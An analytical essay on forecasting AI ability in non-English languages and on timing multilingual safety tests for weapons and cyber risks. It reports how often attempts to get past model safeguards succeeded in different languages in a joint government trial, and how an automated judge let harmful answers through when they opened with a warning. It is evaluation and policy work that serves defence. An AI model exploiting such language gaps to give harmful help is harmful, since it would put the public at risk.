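By the end of 2027, the organisers would publish the list of languages and the number of speakers of each. For each language, native speakers would record 200 requests of the kind they'd make themselves, for example about a sick child or a failed crop. A language would pass if a widely available tool replied by voice and an independent panel of speakers judged at least 80% of the replies correct and easy to understand. Forecasters would then give the probability that, on 21 September 2031, the languages that pass cover at least 50%, 80% and 95% of the 3.4 billion people.

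The 80% pass mark is arbitrary, but evidence about what people use could improve it. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) compares how often people used a chatbot in each language with average scores on *MMLU-ProX*, the knowledge test in 29 languages. In languages that scored below about 65, use was mostly very low, often less than a hundredth of the use of English. Above that, use rose with the score. Adopting 65 as the pass mark would still be a mistake, because the high-scoring languages are mostly European and their speakers also differ from others in income and internet access. A written knowledge test is also a poor guide to how well a tool handles speech. The organisers could repeat the comparison with their own spoken test and set the pass mark at the score where people start to use the tools.

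They should run the whole test in 2027 as well. Models will pass immediately in some languages, and without a first measurement the organisations could later take credit for those results.

Covering half of the people by 2031 seems more likely than not. Languages with tens of millions of speakers, such as Hausa and Amharic, probably account for much of the total. Scores on a science test in those two languages rose by more than 40 points between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Reaching 95% seems unlikely, because it would probably require good speech tools in hundreds of smaller languages, many of which have only a few hours of transcribed audio.

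### Robots and long documents

The same forecasting problem arises wherever most tests cover one setting and people use AI in another. For example, many robot models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers build them on models that can often read several languages, but then train them on robot tasks with English instructions.

In *Beyond English*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such models in simulation with instructions in Chinese, French, Russian and Arabic, all of which have plenty of text online. They also ran each task with no instruction. The table shows how many percentage points lower the success rate was than with English instructions.

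| Model and tasks | Chinese | French | Russian | Arabic | No instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5, all tasks | 39.6 | 38.0 | 41.8 | 41.4 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-GR00T, all tasks | 6.1 | 33.0 | 38.8 | 36.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-GR00T, same scene with different goals | 2.0 | 87.0 | 84.0 | 75.0 | 92.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, picking out objects | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

With French instructions, π0.5 did little better than with none. OpenVLA-OFT scored high in the last row, but it did just as well with no instruction, so it must have relied on the picture. Someone who ran only those tasks, without the comparison, would wrongly conclude that it understood Arabic.

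The researchers narrowed the gap with little effort by adding 50,000 machine-translated questions about pictures and training the model to represent the same question similarly in every language. Its success rate rose from 62.3% to 89.5% in French and from 59.3% to 90.8% in Arabic, and stayed at 95.3% in English. Forecasters would have expected a French-speaking robot too early if they knew only that the underlying model could read French, and might have expected it years too late if they saw only the robot's poor results before this training.

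The benchmark in *One ruler to measure them all* (2025) tests whether models can find facts hidden in long texts in 26 languages. The gap in accuracy between the five languages with the most Wikipedia articles and the five with the fewest grew from 11 points in texts of 8,000 tokens to 34 points in texts of 128,000. A forecaster who had tested only short texts would have missed most of this gap. The United Nations University's *How Far Can AI Read?* describes the results in detail.

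In the longest texts, Polish came first with 88% accuracy, English was sixth with 83.9%, and Chinese was fourth from the bottom with 62.1%. A prediction based on the amount of text in each language would not have ranked Chinese so low. Models often answered that the fact was missing from the Chinese text when it was present. This looks more like excessive caution than an inability to read Chinese, because the instructions allowed "none" as an answer, and adding that option cut accuracy even in English, by 32% in one task. With Korean texts of 128,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 61% to 77% when the researchers gave the instructions in English.

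The models in that test are old, and newer ones may do much better. But the test shows that one awkward step can cause a low score even if it has little to do with the ability people want to forecast.

### A small test for a neglected domain

Developers don't work on some rarely measured domains, but general improvements carry over to them, so the ability may arrive without anyone noticing. InstructGPT gained the ability to follow French instructions this way. In other rarely measured domains, the ability lags because progress depends on data or training that developers haven't provided. Both kinds of domain have few published scores, so a forecaster can't tell them apart without testing.

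A useful test needs only about 50 tasks in the neglected domain, the same tasks in English, and a version with some help, such as English instructions, a corrected answer format or a few examples. It also needs a version that a model can pass only by guessing, like the robot tasks without instructions.

| Score without help | Score with help | Likely situation | What to forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
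| close to English | no need to test | merely unmeasured | the ability has already arrived |
| far below English | close to English | developers have neglected one step | it arrives soon after someone fixes that step |
| far below English | still far below | models lack the knowledge or data | it lags until someone supplies them |

Quechua in 2023 belongs in the second row because GPT-4 answered far more questions correctly after they were translated into English. Local knowledge about Ghana belongs in the third row because models failed many of those questions in English as well.

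Fifty tasks are enough to find large gaps. If a model solves 80% in English and 50% in the other domain, the 30-point gap has a standard error of about 9 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Detecting a five-point gap would take many more tasks, but a gap that small would rarely change a forecast much unless scores were already close to the maximum.

The lesson applies to other domains, such as a small country's tax law or a regional dialect, that share their hardest part with something developers already test. It's less useful when a model has to learn nearly everything from new data, as with a sign language that few people have filmed. Forecasters can better predict progress there by finding out who is collecting recordings, how many hours they have and when they will finish.

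A single test shows how good models are now, but not how fast they are improving. Because abilities in neglected domains can jump with a single release, as ability in Hausa did, the tester should keep the tasks private and run them again on every major new model.

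## When to run safety tests in other languages

A developer that misjudges when its model could give dangerous help in Chichewa may release the model without working safeguards. That is a more serious consequence than the time or money a clinic loses if it misjudges when AI will answer questions well in the language.

The leading developers test new models for abilities that could threaten public safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that these developers set up, lists the main ones in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025): help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and some kinds of autonomous action. The developers' safety policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has to test further or add safeguards. Safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests and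 running separate programs, called classifiers, that screen requests and answers.

Most tests for these dangers are in English, so developers have to decide when to test in other languages.

### Three dates for each language

The timing in any language depends on three dates:

- C, when a publicly available model first crosses the capability threshold in that language
- S, when the safeguards work in that language
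- T, when someone tests the model in that language

If S is later than C, people can misuse the ability in the meantime:

exposure = S − C (or zero, if the safeguards work first)

Safeguards sometimes carry over from English without further work. If they don't, the developer has to find the weakness and repair it. If repairs take *f* months, then S = T + f, and the developer avoids exposure only if

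T ≤ C − f

The test therefore has to happen at least *f* months before the release. It also has to use a model that has the ability, since a weaker one may give no harmful help simply because it can't. Only a test on an unreleased version of the new model meets both conditions.

In a hypothetical example, a developer releases model A in month 0 and another model every four months. Model A is the first to cross the threshold in English. The developer tests other languages once, in month 6, when its latest model is B, and needs two months to make repairs.

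| Language lag | First model over the threshold | Result of the test in month 6 | Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | B, released in month 4 | finds the ability two months after release | months 4 to 8 |
| 12 months | D, released in month 12 | finds nothing | from month 12 until someone tests again and repairs the safeguards |

The same test is too late for one language and too early for the other. Testing too early may do more harm, because the developer then has a reassuring result and no plan to repeat the test.

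Real releases can come faster than this. Anthropic's documents for Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 are dated 30 June, 24 July and 1 September 2026, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 came out ten weeks apart. At that pace, a language that lags English by three months would cross the threshold with the second model after the one that crossed it in English, and a language that lags by 12 months would cross it with the sixth.

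### What prompts a test today

Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level of cyber ability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the company's first model at this level, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), and OpenAI strengthened its protections as a result.

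Neither condition specifies a language. If a model meets one of them in English, OpenAI has to add protections, and it gains little by showing that the model also meets it in Telugu. But OpenAI does need to find out whether the protections work in Telugu.

Anthropic also uses thresholds. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The model falls short of the next threshold, which is replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds.

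Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports risk tests even though the company already had more capable models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on a comparison with Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed, and states that Opus 5 is no more capable overall.

That kind of comparison saves work, but it can fail for individual languages. For instance, two models with almost equal English scores on *MMLU-ProX* were 15 points apart in Wolof. A model that is no stronger overall could still be the first to cross a threshold in some language.

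### Which languages the tests cover

The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has only one section devoted to languages, and it is among the capability results. It covers Global-MMLU, a translated test, and MILU, a set of exam questions in Indian languages. These scores help show whether a model could understand a dangerous request in Tamil, but not whether it would refuse.

The fullest account of industry practice is the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026). Developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and when they do, they choose a few high-resource ones. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 languages, and many focus on harms such as hate speech. Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and advanced cyberattacks are especially concentrated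 in English.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests dividing languages into three tiers. Developers would test fully in the first tier, which they would choose using criteria such as number of speakers, the presence of likely attackers, and the variety of scripts and language families. They would run basic tests in the second. The third tier, for low-resource languages, would get a minimum level of safety and some research funding. Tests of whether people can deliberately get past the safeguards should cover more languages than this, because attackers can use languages that hardly any ordinary customers use.

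The tiers are a sensible way to ration effort, but the brief doesn't specify which languages, or how many, belong in each tier, so a developer could put five languages in the first tier and claim to follow the advice.

In February 2026, India hosted the fourth in a series of global AI summits (Nolan 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Indian firms including Sarvam and BharatGen signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments there, according to Telecomlive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. They agreed to publish statistics on how people use AI and to improve how they evaluate AI systems across languages and cultures.

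Both commitments are voluntary. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, the usage statistics are due by the next summit, but the evaluations have no deadline. Companies are expected to report progress through existing channels, such as the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework. A company could meet the evaluation commitment by publishing more scores on knowledge tests in Hindi and Tamil, without testing its safeguards in either language.

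### Testing the model and the product separately

Safeguards tend to be weaker outside English, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that nobody is sure whether the model or the classifiers around it are to blame. It therefore recommends testing the model by itself and then the finished product. As a rough formula,

chance that a harmful answer reaches the user = m × c

where *m* is the chance that the model gives a harmful answer and *c* the chance that the classifiers miss it. The numbers below are invented.

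| | Model gives a harmful answer (m) | Classifiers miss it (c) | Harmful answer reaches the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Another language | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| The same language, model retrained to the English level | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| The same language, classifiers improved to the English level | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |

A test of the product alone would show that it fails 50 times as often as in English, but not why. The developer might spend months retraining the model when better classifiers would have removed almost all of the difference. The formula assumes that the two failures are independent, but a request that causes the model to fail may also cause the classifiers to fail.

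Anthropic is well placed to do this because Fable and Mythos are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Its card specifies which one each test used.

### The joint test led by Singapore

Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint trial of multilingual safety testing with Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. It published a first account, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, in February 2025 and the full report that June. The full report is also available as Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

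The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They used human and machine translation, and native speakers checked the results. The full set for each language had 699 prompts in five categories: 251 on attempts to get past safeguards, 148 on privacy, and 100 each on violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. Some languages had only part of the set. Cantonese, for example, had 148 prompts.

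Two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered the prompts. Another language model, the "judge", graded every answer as acceptable or unacceptable and marked whether it was a refusal. Native speakers then graded the answers too, and the main results use their grades.

On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Vij and colleagues don't say which model was which. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15 points of the English results.

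Results on particular kinds of test differed more between languages than the averages did. In French, both models were within about a point of their English results overall, but they did 8 to 10 points worse against deliberate attempts to get past safeguards and 6 to 8 points better on one set of privacy questions. In Japan's own test, such attempts succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English with one model, and 33% and 23% with the other. Japanese is a high-resource language, so a developer can't assume that safeguards are weak only in languages with little text.

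In Swahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 points within a category. A good result for one model is therefore poor evidence about another, and safeguards that have started to work in a language may not work there in a later model.

### Where automated grading went wrong

The judge disagreed with people in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages:

| Language | Judge and people disagreed |
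| --- | --- |
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |

Most often, the judge accepted an answer with harmful details because it opened with a warning. Farsi speakers tend to explain before they refuse, but the judge usually overlooked a refusal in Farsi unless it came at the very beginning. The judge also rejected a story about a character with an Afghan name who used illegal ammunition, but accepted the English version, in which he was called Caleb.

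Japan published detailed counts for the 400 crime, privacy and intellectual property prompts:

| | Answers that people found unacceptable | How many of these the judge caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First model | 81 | 41 |
| Second model | 30 | 11 |

The judge missed 59 of the 111 unacceptable answers. A developer who relied on it would have reported a failure rate of about 10% for the first model, when the native speakers found 20%.

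The judge never rejected an answer that people accepted, so people wouldn't need to recheck its rejections. But that saves little work, because the judge rejected only 41 of the first model's 400 answers. People could save more work by regrading a random 100 of the 359 answers it accepted. They would find about 11 bad ones, enough to show that the true failure rate is roughly twice the reported one.

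The real disagreement between the annotators and the judge may have been larger, because the annotators could see the judge's verdict while they graded, which may have influenced them. In several languages, a single person did all the grading.

Some of the good safety results also came from a lack of ability. Many Telugu answers counted as harmless because they had nothing to do with the question. On one French prompt, the model misunderstood its instructions and gave an acceptable answer by accident. Passes like these are the least reliable guide to how the next model will behave, because it may understand the question.

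A model can also give harmful help to people who prompt it in a language it writes poorly. One of the two models answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. When a language becomes a safety concern may therefore depend mostly on how well models read it, and they can usually read a language long before they can write it well. Cyber abilities may arrive especially early because much of the output is code. But help with a biological weapon involves long explanations, which a user may need in their own language.

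Developers should therefore plan safety tests around the shortest plausible lag. Someone planning a Telugu help desk can use a middle estimate, because being a few months early is about as bad as being a few months late. But running a safety test too early only wastes some money, as long as the developer repeats it.

The joint exercise didn't cover weapons or advanced cyberattacks, and both models are now very old. Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"* describes the institutes' next exercise, which tested AI agents for information leaks, fraud and cybersecurity threats.

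### Is English a safe upper bound?

A developer might argue that English tests are enough. Models usually do best in English, so a model that can't help with a weapon in English presumably can't in Telugu either.

In general science and programming, English tests usually don't understate what a model can do. The best models score at least as high in English as in nearly every other language, and the exceptions are small or come from faulty tests. But the Frontier Model Forum objects that some technical knowledge exists mainly in other languages, so English tests may miss some of a model's abilities. Romanou and colleagues provide some support for this, having found that commercial models did better on regional questions in the original language than in English translation.

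Those were ordinary exam questions, and the brief cites no measurement of the effect for weapons or cyberattacks. The objection seems most plausible for cyberattacks on local systems. If the manuals for a railway's signalling software exist only in Korean, a model may answer questions about them more accurately in Korean. Developers could check this easily by writing questions whose answers come from Korean, Russian or Chinese technical sources and asking each in both the original language and English. If the English scores are just as high, the upper bound holds for that field.

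There is a further problem with the claim. The Frontier Model Forum wants tests to measure uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it:

uplift = success with the model − success without it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people attempting a difficult laboratory task in English succeed 30% of the time with a search engine and 50% with a search engine and the model. In another language, where there is much less information on the web, they succeed 10% of the time without the model and 40% with it. A model could thus be less capable in a language and still provide more uplift there, in this case 30 points compared with 20. The difference would be smaller if people could translate English web pages. To determine the uplift in each language, testers need to measure what people can do in that language without the model.

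The danger also depends on the place. The same advice about a pathogen matters more in a country with weak controls on biological materials.

English results can't be used as an upper or lower limit on how often safeguards fail in other languages. Safeguards usually did better in English, but in the joint test English did worse on privacy than some other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

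### Cost, experts and secrecy

The Frontier Model Forum gives no costs, but those of simple refusal tests can be roughly estimated. Assuming a native speaker needs three minutes per answer, grading 699 answers takes about 35 hours. Testing 20 languages for five releases a year would take about 3,500 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. Having two people grade every answer would double that. Translating and updating the prompts would add more, but a company that trains leading models can easily afford the total.

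Finding the right people for tests about weapons is much harder, because they need to know the science and speak the language fluently. There may be few native Amharic-speaking virologists willing to do this work for an AI company. A developer can pair a virologist with a translator, but then the translator has to see the dangerous material and may not recognise a technical error.

Governments can help with these tests, and they can sometimes find the speakers they need at home. In the joint test, Canada supplied the Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu speakers. The Frontier Model Forum sees government institutes as natural partners because they can bring together local experts and provide secure facilities.

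The need for secrecy slows testing in other languages. The organisers of the joint test put their prompts on a public website, which is reasonable for questions about pirated software, but detailed questions about making a pathogen more dangerous can't be published. Each extra language adds translators, graders and software services that might leak such questions. Export-control laws may also forbid showing some of them to people in other countries, including the native speakers a developer wants to hire.

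Leaked or published test questions can end up in training data, and this is harder to detect when the questions have been translated. Developers therefore need to keep the questions private and replace them regularly.

Poor translation can make a test meaningless. In one English prompt from the joint test, the user asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for "copy", so a model that helped with the Malay request hadn't necessarily failed.

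### Choosing a policy

Testing in English first and other languages later takes the least work. This makes sense when testing for dangerous abilities, because they usually appear in English first and one positive result is enough to require safeguards in every language. But it's a bad policy for testing the safeguards themselves, because once a model has a dangerous ability in English, it may have it on the same day in every language it reads well, including French, Hindi and Japanese.

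Testing all priority languages before every release avoids this delay. This is practical for tests of refusals, but not for full studies of uplift, which need scarce experts and many participants. It also leaves out every language that isn't on the priority list.

The remaining policy is to run a quick ability test in many languages on each new model, and to test the safeguards in a language once the model's score in it crosses a set level. This works better than a fixed schedule when lags are uncertain. Swahili's lag grew so much between GPT-4 and GPT-4o that a developer who used the first lag to schedule the Swahili safeguard test would have tested the wrong model.

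OpenAI's science scores in five African languages show how such a rule might work. Suppose the rule requires safety tests in any language where a model scores at least 60%. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 reached that level only in Swahili, while GPT-4o reached it in all five languages. The rule would have avoided wasted tests of the two older models in the other four languages, then required tests in all four at once for GPT-4o. A developer who only then began looking for Hausa and Amharic speakers would have had to delay the release or skip the tests.

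The quick test can also underestimate a model's ability, because faulty translations and answer formats lower scores. The safety test would then come too late. The score that triggers it should therefore be low, perhaps well below the English score of the first model that crossed the threshold. An unnecessary test of refusals takes one person about a week for each language, while a missed one may leave a dangerous ability unprotected until the next release.

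The best policy is probably a combination:

| What to test | Languages | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous abilities | English, plus questions based on technical sources in a few other languages | before every major release |
| Safeguards, in the model and the product separately | all priority languages | before release, for every model over a threshold in English |
| Safeguards in the remaining languages | any language whose score on a cheap test crosses a set level | before release of the model that crosses it, and for every later model |
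| Full studies of uplift | a few languages, chosen by the likely threat | when a model is near a threshold |

The third row doesn't help with languages that have no test. For those, developers could use translation quality as a rough substitute, and rely on classifiers that treat with caution any request they can't interpret. Such classifiers would sometimes block harmless questions from people who already get the worst service, so developers should use them only for the most dangerous subjects.

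Even a good policy fails if testing takes too long. Four months passed between the first account of the joint test and the full report, and in that time Google replaced Gemma 2 with Gemma 3. A developer that releases a model every ten weeks needs to have translators, graders and secure questions ready before the model is.
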